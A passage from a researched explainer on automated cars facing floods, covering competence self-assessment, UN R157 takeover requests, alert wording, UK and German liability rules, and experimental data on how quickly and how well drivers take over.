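The gradient $\nabla_s$ shows which small change in $s$ would raise the five probabilities fastest, and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. The policy then acts on the altered description. In effect, the agent acts as if it were in a nearby situation where it would expect its policy to succeed.

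Valiente and Pilly tested this version on simulated robot-arm tasks and a second version, which uses a language model, on household tasks described in text. Both handled new tasks much better than comparable agents without such self-assessment. However, unlike a car that misjudges deep water, a robot arm that misses a simulated object can try again, and each failure improves the estimate of competence for the next attempt.

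A more basic problem is that, in an unfamiliar situation such as a flooded road, the competence estimate can be as unreliable as the policy it assesses. The method looks for the internal description with the highest predicted success, and the predictor has learned from the agent's past experience. If all of that experience was on dry or merely wet roads, the description with the highest predicted success may well be that of an ordinary road, and the policy would then act as if the water weren't there.

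### Should the car adapt without asking?

There is a reasonable case for adapting without asking the driver. The car doesn't have to wait for anyone to wake up, it can adapt even with no driver, and it doesn't constantly bother people about ordinary rain. The cost example can show how good the adapted policy would have to be. Suppose adapting costs 2 for slower driving, plus 1,000 if the water is deep and the adapted policy still drives in. If the water is deep with probability $p$, and the policy drives into deep water with probability $r$, the expected cost is $2 + 1000\,r p$.

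At a 10% probability of deep water, asking the attentive driver carries a loss of 15, so adapting is better only if $r$ is below 13%. With the driver who fails half the time, the alternative is to stop, which carries a loss of 30, and the limit on $r$ rises to 28%. At a 30% probability of deep water, the limits fall to about 8% and 9%. A distracted driver therefore makes adapting more attractive, but the policy still has to respond correctly to most real floods. In *Fail2Drive*, strong driving models kept following their lane when the road was blocked, which is a reason to doubt that current policies would respond correctly.

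Testing could settle the question for a fixed policy. If its true failure rate were 13%, it would get through 22 floods without a failure less than 5% of the time. A developer with a test track could easily arrange 22 floods. Testing is harder for a policy that changes during the drive, because the version in use when the car reaches a flood may never have existed before. The developer would have to test the whole adaptation procedure from many different starting conditions, using floods similar to those on real roads in depth, light and speed of flow.

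Adapting without asking the driver seems defensible when mistakes show up early and the car can reverse them. Rain usually meets both conditions. If the car's new following distance is still too short, a slight skid will reveal it, and the car can leave more room. In a flood, however, the first clear sign of a mistake may be that the wheels no longer touch the road.

A designer might therefore let the car adapt by itself only by becoming more cautious, and require a person's approval before it drives on through something unfamiliar. This restriction is sensible, but the car must be able to stop as well as slow down. The San Antonio car slowed when it detected the water but still drove in.

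## What the alert should say, when it should come and what it changes in law

A car that asks its driver for help has to convey its belief about the road in a signal the driver can use within seconds. Raja and colleagues recommend communicating the anomaly, which leaves open when the signal should come, whether the driver should hear, see or feel it, and how much it should explain.

For Level 3 cars, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) answers part of this. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The maximum speed for these systems was 60 km/h in the original version and is now 130 km/h. *UN R157* (2022), from the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists four later supplements, the last from 2025, and doesn't describe any of them as changing the timing of takeover requests.

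### When the request has to come

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. How early it must come depends on why the system has to hand over.

| Cause | Example | When the request is due |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The motorway exit on the car's route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | As soon as the system detects it |
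| Failure | A broken sensor | As soon as the system detects it; after a severe failure, the car may begin its own stop at once |

The request starts with a visual signal plus sound, vibration or both, and the car switches off any film on its own screens. Within four seconds, the signal must become more insistent and include vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. Until then it keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks its path.

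For a planned event, these rules imply a minimum distance. A car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's target limit for this manoeuvre. The request therefore has to come about 200 metres before the exit, or about 525 metres at 130 km/h.

When the hazard is a flood, the car may not have ten seconds. If it is travelling at 60 km/h and detects water 100 metres ahead, it will reach the water in six seconds, four seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre would normally begin. To wait ten seconds and then brake gently to a stop within the 100 metres, it could be travelling at no more than about 32 km/h when it detected the water.

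Regulation 157 allows the car to stop sooner. The system must be able to stop for a blocked lane, and 100 metres is plenty of room for that at 60 km/h. But the car has to classify the water as blocking the lane. If it classifies the water as bad weather, one of the regulation's examples of an unplanned event, it could issue a request on time, slow down a little and drive into the water while waiting for the driver to respond.

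A flood warning can make an unplanned event more like a planned one. If the car receives a warning for a stretch of road five kilometres ahead, it can treat the start of that stretch as the end of its operational design domain. At 60 km/h, it has five minutes to find a suitable place to hand over.

A takeover request can also come too early. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that takeovers improve when the time budget is longer than the driver needs, but get worse again when it is unnecessarily long. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. They also cite Huang and Pitts, who warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong. An early request about a flood five kilometres away would therefore need to include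 the distance.

### Checking that someone can answer

A takeover request is useful only if the driver can respond. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, closed eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have indicated an available driver within the last 30 seconds, the car gives a distinct warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

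These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves. A car that relied only on the required signs of availability could therefore treat this driver as attentive and ask for help when it should stop.

The regulation is stricter at the moment of transfer. If the driver responds by taking hold of the steering wheel, the system may switch itself off only after confirming that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. A driver holding the wheel can also switch the system off by overriding it with a pedal, and the regulation lists no gaze check for that case. A driver startled by the alert could therefore take control without looking properly at the road.

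### Sound, light and vibration

A light works only if the driver is looking roughly toward it, while sound and vibration also reach a driver looking at a phone. Liang and colleagues list measurements by Yoon and colleagues, who compared seven kinds of signal in an urgent takeover with little traffic. The drivers were either talking on the phone or watching a video. The table gives the average time in seconds until their first deliberate control action.

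| Signal | Phone call | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Light and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Light and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster on average to a pair of signals than to a single one. At 60 km/h, a car travels 5 metres in that time. Adding a third signal did not make drivers respond any faster. This supports the rule that a request must use at least two channels from the start, and it suggests that waiting up to four seconds to add vibration makes little difference when the driver is awake.

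The choice of channel matters less than the variation in response times. For most signals, the standard deviation was about one second, more than three times the time saved by adding a second channel. Vibration may help a sleepy driver more than these figures suggest, since everyone in this comparison was busy with something.

The channels also differ in how much information they can carry. A vibrating seat can wake the driver but can't easily explain that there is water on the road. Speech can, but a twelve-word warning takes nearly five seconds at about two and a half words a second. In that time, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 80 metres if it hasn't begun to brake, so if the flood is 100 metres away, the most useful words have to come first.

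### An action, a reason, or both

Regulation 157 requires the car to show the driver a picture of hands on a steering wheel when it requests a takeover. Manufacturers can choose whether to add explanatory text. The best-known experiment on whether an explanation helps concerns automatic braking.

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015), 64 people drove in a simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what it was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both, and some heard no message. Those who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but reported more negative feelings.

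In a flood, safety matters more than a pleasant drive, so this result favours giving both the action and the reason. The evidence is indirect, however, because the participants were already driving when they heard the message, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading. The reason given was also simple and correct, and the participants could check it by looking through the windscreen.

The following alerts show what this choice could mean for a car that is approaching the water and has begun to brake.

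| Alert | What the driver still has to find out | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Take over now." | What is wrong, where it is, and whether the car is already braking | Seeing what looks like wet asphalt and driving on |
| "Car is braking. Take over now." | Why it is braking | Taking it for a false alarm and pressing the accelerator |
| "Possible deep water ahead. Car is braking. Take over now." | How deep the water is, and whether there is a safe way round | Misjudging the depth and driving in |

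The bare command leaves the driver the most to do. It works best when the danger is obvious at a glance, such as a lorry across the road. But standing water can look like an ordinary wet surface, so the driver may look straight at it and not recognise the hazard.

An alert that also says what the car is doing can make matters worse if the driver sees no reason for the action. The driver may press the accelerator while holding the wheel, which can switch off the automated system and the braking that would have kept the car out of the water. Giving the reason is useful mainly because it prevents this mistake. It also directs the driver's attention to the road surface rather than, for example, the mirrors.

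Even the most detailed alert leaves the driver to judge the depth of muddy water, which is difficult to see from a car. The safest alert would spare the driver that judgement with a message such as "Possible deep water. Stopping. Do not drive on", and the car would prompt the driver to take over only after it had stopped.

### When the car explains itself

An alert can give a reason only if the car's software can provide one. A learned policy outputs a path or a steering angle, without a reason. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) altered such a policy to provide a reason and tested it in a real car.

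Their planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It proposes several possible paths, computes a list of numbers $z_i$ that describes each path in its surroundings, and scores how closely the path resembles human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last step with two new ones:

$$r_i = R'(C(z_i))$$

The classifier $C$ rates how well the situation matches concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new scoring layer $R'$ takes only these ratings as input, and the car takes the path with the highest score $r_i$. Because every decision depends on the concepts, they are part of its cause, unlike an explanation that a separate program generates afterwards. In simulation, the altered planner differed from the original by less than 1% on every measure.

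They then showed the ratings as percentages on the dashboard while an experienced safety driver tested the car on private ground. The driver misunderstood the car in three situations.

- The car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up passengers. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, it drove on.
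- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there wasn't one. The car stopped in the same place after the team had removed the cone.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to start the tests at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that only a separate set of rules had stopped the car.

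The cyclist case is the most relevant to handoffs. The planner's good behaviour had made the driver too confident in it, and the explanation corrected this before anything went wrong. In an online study with 120 people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations and asked participants how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken idea. Agreement averaged 3.37 among those who had seen the real explanations and 5.46 among those who had seen a generic one.

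Neither test measured whether anyone took over faster or more safely. The safety driver was a trained professional who was watching the car and had time to repeat a puzzling stop and test a theory about it. A driver who looks up from a book 100 metres before a flood doesn't have that time. So this kind of display may be more useful for teaching drivers about the car's weaknesses over many trips than as an alert in an emergency.

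The traffic cone example also shows that an explanation can correctly report why the software acted and still be wrong about the road. The planner stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle, but there was no such vehicle. On recorded data, only 23% of the labels the concept classifier assigned were correct on average. The set of concepts is also fixed in advance, so a planner without a concept for deep water would have to describe the flood using the closest concept available.

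### Turning a belief into a reason

The alert should report the possibility with the greatest expected loss, even if another is more likely. Suppose the methods described earlier give a 30% probability of deep water, 60% of wet asphalt and 10% of something else. Wet asphalt is twice as likely as deep water, but the driver needs to do nothing about it, and its expected loss is almost zero. Deep water has an expected loss of 300, based on the loss of 1,000 assigned earlier to driving into it.

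The car then needs to back this up with evidence that influenced its belief and that the driver can understand or verify. It can rank its evidence by how much each item changed the odds. In the earlier flood example, the alarm changed them most, but telling a driver that "the camera image is unusual" doesn't help. Better reasons would be "flood warning for this road" or "cars stopped ahead", which the driver can check at a glance.

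The alert's wording should match the car's estimated probability of the hazard. "Deep water ahead" is fair at 90%, but at 30% it would be wrong seven times out of ten, so "possible deep water" is more accurate.

A confident but wrong reason can be worse than none. If the car attributes the row of stopped vehicles to a breakdown and alerts the driver with "Broken-down vehicle ahead", the driver may sensibly steer round the vehicles and into the water that stopped them. An alert with no reason would at least leave the driver looking for the cause.

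Some invented figures show how accurate a reason has to be. Say the driver fails to deal with the flood 15% of the time after a bare alert, 5% of the time after a correct reason and 50% of the time after a wrong one. If the reason is correct with probability $q$, giving it is better than leaving it out when

$$0.05\,q + 0.50\,(1-q) < 0.15$$

This requires $q$ to be above about 78%. If the alert's reasons were right only 23% of the time, the driver would fail in 40% of cases. When the car is unsure of the cause, it can report what it has observed instead. Saying "Cars stopped ahead, road surface unclear" commits the car to much less than a diagnosis would, and the driver is less likely to rule out water.

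Wrong explanations also damage trust. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2025), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives with correct or faulty explanations. Faulty explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in it, and led them to rate its driving lower even though the driving was identical. Some of this lost trust may be healthy if the car really is unreliable. But a driver who has heard several faulty explanations may also dismiss the correct one about the flood.

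Language models could make this problem more common because they can produce a fluent reason for almost any scene, normal or not. A designer who uses one to word alerts should restrict it to facts that the car's other systems have established.

### Showing uncertainty all the time

A car can also show its uncertainty throughout the drive, so that a request to take over doesn't come as a complete surprise. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. In a simulator with snowy conditions, only some drivers saw a display of how well the car could cope. Those drivers trusted the car less than the others did. They also spent less time looking at the road, but took control faster when they needed to.

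Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had seen the symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they seemed to understand the situation better. In this study, however, the drivers with the uncertainty information trusted the car more. The two results can both be true, because a driver may trust a car less after learning that it has limits, or more after learning that it signals them reliably. Faster and safer takeovers matter more here than whether trust rose or fell.

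Both displays work only if the car's confidence is low when it is about to fail. In the flood, a fair-weather policy may classify the water as wet asphalt with high confidence, and the display would then reassure the driver. A continuous display should therefore use a separate monitor for unfamiliar conditions and outside information such as flood warnings, as well as the policy's confidence.

### Why frequent alerts lose their effect

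In the earlier example, the car should ask an attentive driver for help once the probability of deep water rises above 1%. At that threshold, up to 99 in 100 requests could be unnecessary. The example included a fixed penalty for each disturbance but left out the growing risk that the driver learns to ignore the car.

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), participants worked on a task while alarms went off, only some of which were real. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so if half the alarms were real, they responded to about half. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

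Suppose a car passed every alarm from the camera monitor SelfOracle to a driver who behaved this way. At SelfOracle's looser threshold, only 28% of alarms were correct, so the driver would ignore 72% of requests. This exceeds the two-thirds limit in the earlier example, so the false alarms alone would make asking the driver pointless.

This is probably too pessimistic for a real car, because ignoring an alarm in a laboratory isn't dangerous and most drivers would at least look up if a car prompted them to steer. But it is still a good reason to separate the alarm from the alert. The alarm can go off often if it only starts a second look or makes the car ease off the accelerator. The car should request a takeover much less often, and only after the second look or a flood warning.

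An understandable false alarm may do less harm than one that seems random. Lees and Lee (2007) compared the two in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*. Alarms without any apparent cause reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, but unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did not. If a car stops for a large puddle, the alert "possible deep water" may preserve more of the driver's trust than an unexplained chime, because the driver can see what prompted it.

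### Who is responsible after the request

At Level 2, an alert transfers no legal responsibility, because the driver is already responsible. Under the UN rules for driver assistance, which the EU publishes on EUR-Lex, these systems assist the driver but never replace them. At Level 3, a takeover request can start a period after which the driver becomes liable. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets this out in detail.

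The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who is in an authorised self-driving car and in a position to control it, but is not doing so because a self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. This immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or having no licence can still be an offence.

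A takeover request starts what the Act calls the transition period. The immunity continues during this period and ends with it, whether or not the person has taken over. The Act gives no number of seconds. It requires the government to set rules designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the request, including people with disabilities;
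- the period is long enough to prepare for taking control and to take it;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives a further signal when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a person who has not taken over by then.

Suppose the period is ten seconds and the car asks for help 200 metres before the water. If the car speeds during those ten seconds, the user-in-charge is still immune. If the user does nothing, the immunity ends after ten seconds. But if the car then breaks its duty to deal safely with the lack of a response, for example by driving on into the flood, the user is not guilty of an offence that results from that failure.

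A user who takes over after six seconds becomes the driver and is responsible for what they do next. They keep some protection if an offence results from something the car did before the handover, such as approaching the water too fast. They lose this protection if the offence also results from their own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court might count the alert among those circumstances. It could reasonably expect more caution from someone the car had warned about deep water than from someone who had heard only a chime.

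The content of the alert therefore matters in law, even though the five requirements don't include giving a reason. Records of the alert matter too, because a person claiming the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. To rely on the exception for a car that failed to respond safely, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

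The immunity also does not cover an offence that arises from where the car has stopped if the user-in-charge voluntarily leaves it there. A person who climbs out in a flood because water is coming through the doors has a good argument that they did not do so voluntarily, but the Act does not define the word in these sections, so they could still lose the immunity.

None of this protects drivers in Britain yet. The part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that allows the government to authorise self-driving cars was not in force as of June 2026, and without an authorised car nobody can be a user-in-charge. The government expects to complete the scheme in late 2027. Some other parts already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that wider rules against tampering with self-driving equipment and software began on 1 January 2026.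 Digital Policy Alert gives 15 May as the start date of the permit scheme for automated passenger services. New rules will restrict the marketing of driver assistance as self-driving from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

Germany puts more of the burden on the driver. Under its Road Traffic Act, which has covered Level 3 systems since 2017, the person who switches the system on counts as the driver even while the car drives itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to. They must also take over without delay if they notice, or should notice because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

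This matters most when the alarm fails. If the car heads for a flood without alerting anyone, the British rules would leave the user-in-charge immune from prosecution for how it drives, while a German driver could be at fault for not reacting to water that was plain to see. The German rule gives people a reason to glance up in a thunderstorm, but also makes them responsible for noticing some of the conditions the car was supposed to monitor.

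### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved much broader rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it. The other is a global technical regulation for countries including the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of this regulation, and can give notice if it finds it cannot do so.

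Regulation 185 is not in force yet. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations notified the countries concerned that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027.

The new rules cover Level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a description of the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer may therefore have to justify its alerts with evidence about how drivers respond to them.

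A system that relies on a person as its fallback must also verify that the person is ready before handing over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the software company AUTOCRYPT. An April 2026 proposal for the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), defines zones where the person might need to look, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Looking at just one zone could be enough, depending on the system and the situation. For a flood, that zone would have to be the windscreen, since a driver who checked only the mirrors would not have seen the water.

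## How fast and how well drivers take over when asked

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand the scene, put their hands and feet in place, decide what to do and act. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate control action. In many experiments, an action counts as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or moved a pedal 10% of its range, because smaller movements may only steady the car. Takeover time doesn't measure whether the action was sensible, so it can be short even when the driver does something dangerous.

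### Why the hands are ready first

A driver can reach for the wheel while still looking up, because reaching requires no knowledge of the road. Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers need to get into position changes little between situations, probably because it depends more on reflex than on judgement. Drivers take longer to understand a scene when it is harder to interpret.

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, timed the two parts of the takeover separately. Thirty drivers in a simulator watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h. When they heard the request, they pressed a button to switch to manual driving and then used the pedals or the wheel. They took 3.1 seconds on average to press the button, whether the car ahead was braking hard or keeping its speed.

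The time from pressing the button to the driver's first deliberate action varied far more, from 0.05 to 21.2 seconds. It averaged 2.7 seconds when the car ahead braked hard and 5.3 seconds when that car kept its speed. When the car ahead kept its speed, the driver's first action was to accelerate in more than half of the drives.

That was harmless in the experiment because there was nothing to avoid. But a driver who looks up at a flood that resembles wet asphalt might respond the same way, because they would also see nothing to avoid. The robotaxi in San Antonio drove into the water on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. At that speed, a car would cover about 150 metres in the 8.4 seconds that drivers took, on average, to make their first action after the request.

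### What the average of 2.72 seconds leaves out

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues repeat these figures in their review and find no agreement on a single takeover time for all situations.

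A car at 40 mph covers 49 metres in 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time, and 179 metres in ten seconds. If the driver then brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², the car needs another 32 metres to stop. With an average takeover time, the car therefore travels about 81 metres from the request to a standstill.

The 19.79-second average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so participants had little reason to hurry. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which used the same data, excluded it as an outlier. The other averages were all 8.7 seconds or less.

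Individual drivers vary much more than these averages do. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested takeovers without time pressure and found individual times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. If 19 drivers take over in 2 seconds and one needs 16, their average is 2.7 seconds, but at 40 mph the slow driver's car travels 286 metres before the driver touches the controls.

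Zhang and colleagues point out that reported average takeover times are too short because studies could not include drivers who never reacted. They also note that crash risk depends on the extreme cases rather than the mean, and they say their analysis can't establish which time budget is safe.

### Phones, traffic, age and practice

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which removes many of the differences between experiments. The last column of the table gives their results as distance traveled at 40 mph.

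| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | +24 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +24 m |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s | +21 m |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +9 m |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +5 m |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | −10 m |
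| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −18 m |

(The results for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation rest on five or fewer studies each.)

Takeover time depends on the time budget as well as the driver, because drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. An average of 2 seconds in an urgent test therefore shows how fast people can act when they recognise an emergency, but is weaker evidence of how fast they will act when they don't recognise one.

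Drivers take over far more slowly when using a handheld device than when watching a film on a fixed screen, partly because they have to put the device down. Zhang and colleagues report that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the signal. They recommend banning drivers from using handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Talking on the phone seems to slow drivers less. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, younger drivers on an empty road took 2.58 seconds to take over without a task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Dense traffic raised the time without a task to 3.52 seconds. Du (2024) cites studies in which heavy traffic also led to more collisions.

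Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but compensate by being more cautious, for example by taking control promptly even when they don't have to, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. This compensation can fail when the other task is demanding, as in the weather experiment described below.

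Practice may bias the averages more than age does. In 92 of the 129 studies, participants went through more than one condition, so many of their takeovers were not their first. The owner of a Level 3 car might go months between requests, and a request during a flood could be their first urgent one.

### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) had 32 BMW employees travel at 120 km/h in a moving simulator while they did a visual task on a tablet or console screen. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless. A vehicle ahead hid an accident in the right-hand lane and swerved aside when the takeover request came. Half the participants were then 5 seconds from hitting the crashed cars, and half were 7 seconds away. A comparison group drove the same route by hand, without a warning.

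| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and sideways acceleration. Drivers given two more seconds began to act over a second later and used the remaining time for the manoeuvre. The middle lane was free, so they could have steered round the accident without braking, but many braked anyway. Three drivers in the 5-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

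The drivers who had been using the automation produced two to three times the acceleration of those who had been driving all along. Even with 7 seconds, they manoeuvred more harshly than manual drivers with 5, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been absorbed in another task. The groups were small (28 automated and 13 manual drives), and the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not statistically significant. Harsh manoeuvres matter more in a flood than in this experiment, since tyres on a wet road may not have enough grip for 6.8 m/s².

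The choice of action also affected the risk in Peng and colleagues' experiment. When the car ahead braked, they counted a takeover as high-risk if the two cars came within 1.5 seconds of a collision at their current speeds. Each extra second between the button and the first action raised the odds of a high-risk takeover by 24%, while braking as the first action lowered them by 78%. In their statistical model, braking first reduced the odds as much as acting seven seconds sooner. The drivers chose their own response, so those who braked first may have differed in other ways too, but the result is a good reason not to judge takeovers only by how quickly drivers act.

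A driver's first action does not mean that they are fully in control. In a paper for the 25th ESV conference on vehicle safety, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may take about 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. At 40 mph, the car covers more than 700 metres in 40 seconds. A driver who steers round one flooded stretch could reach the next while still driving worse than usual.

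### Taking over in fog, snow and rain

Weather that the car's policy doesn't fit can also make the driver's task harder. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles* with 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. Each took over four times in a simulator, in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, at either 30 or 60 mph. They were reading aloud from a tablet when the car detected a stationary vehicle in its lane and asked them to take over, 20 seconds before it would reach the vehicle.

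The times in the table are averages for both age groups, counted from the request. The time to collision is how long the car would have taken to hit the stationary vehicle if it had kept its speed, measured when the car had fully changed lanes.

| | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 1,000 m | 400 m | 200 m | 100 m |
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.6 s |
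| First deliberate action | 3.8 s | 3.8 s | 4.0 s | 4.3 s |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 8.8 s | 10.8 s | 16.3 s | 18.8 s |
| Time to collision | 9.4 s | 7.3 s | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |

The takeover times in the third row differ little, and weather had no statistically significant overall effect on them. But drivers in fog changed lanes so late that they had less than a third as much time to spare as in clear weather. Li and colleagues counted collisions, departures from the road and cases with less than 1.5 seconds to collision. There were 50 of these in the 76 drives in fog, 23 in snow, and two in clear weather and rain combined.

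The main reason is probably that the drivers couldn't see the stationary vehicle when the request came. At 60 mph, the request came 536 metres before the vehicle, which was visible in the fog only from about 100 metres. A driver who kept to that speed would have seen it about 16 seconds into the 20-second budget, with less than four seconds left.

Older drivers took an average of 4.3 seconds to act, compared with 3.6 for younger drivers, and had 44 of the 75 incidents. In fog, younger drivers took longer to take over, almost as long as older ones, and both groups had many incidents. Earlier experiments had found older drivers at least as safe as younger ones, but those experiments took place in clear weather and sometimes used less absorbing tasks, such as answering questions on a hands-free phone.

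Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that fog had no significant effect on takeover time, type of response or risk. Their fog was lighter, with visibility of 140 metres, and the car ahead was never more than about 90 metres away when the request came. Drivers could see it and its brake lights throughout. The two results are consistent if fog is dangerous mainly when it hides what the driver has to respond to.

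The same distinction may explain why rain alone often has a modest effect. *Context-Sensitive Auditory Takeover Warning Under Weather and Scenario Demands* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 women in a simulator in two kinds of weather. The drivers rated takeovers in rain as more demanding, but the weather had a less clear effect on the main measures of driving and safety.

Floodwater is more like the vehicle hidden in fog, because a driver can look straight at it without recognising how deep it is. None of these experiments tested a flood, and Li and colleagues' simulator left out the effect of weather on the road surface. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that rain and snow greatly reduce a road's friction. A driver who recognises the water and brakes hard could therefore need more distance to slow down than the simulated drivers did.

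### What simulators can show

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the studies' 2.72-second average with 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds by their calculation. This difference may not mean that people take over faster in real cars, because the manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, while many participants in the simulators were reading or holding a tablet.

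*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) notes a similar problem in its own real-vehicle tests. The participants were young, experienced and attentive, so the paper treats their takeover times as relatively short reference values.

In a simulator, drivers may react more slowly than on real roads because they know they can't be hurt, or faster because they expect something to happen. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports that some participants could roughly predict when the takeover would come, and that its reaction times may be shorter than those on real roads, where automated drives are longer and requests are rarer.

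Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared takeover times in a simulator with those in a Tesla on the road and found that the two distributions were strongly correlated. This supports using simulators, although correlated times aren't necessarily equal. The drivers were also monitoring the road, so the comparison doesn't show whether people absorbed in a film behave the same way in both settings.

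Simulators are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting exact times. Handheld devices will probably slow drivers on real roads too, though the figure of 1.33 seconds may not hold there.

### Fixed time budgets

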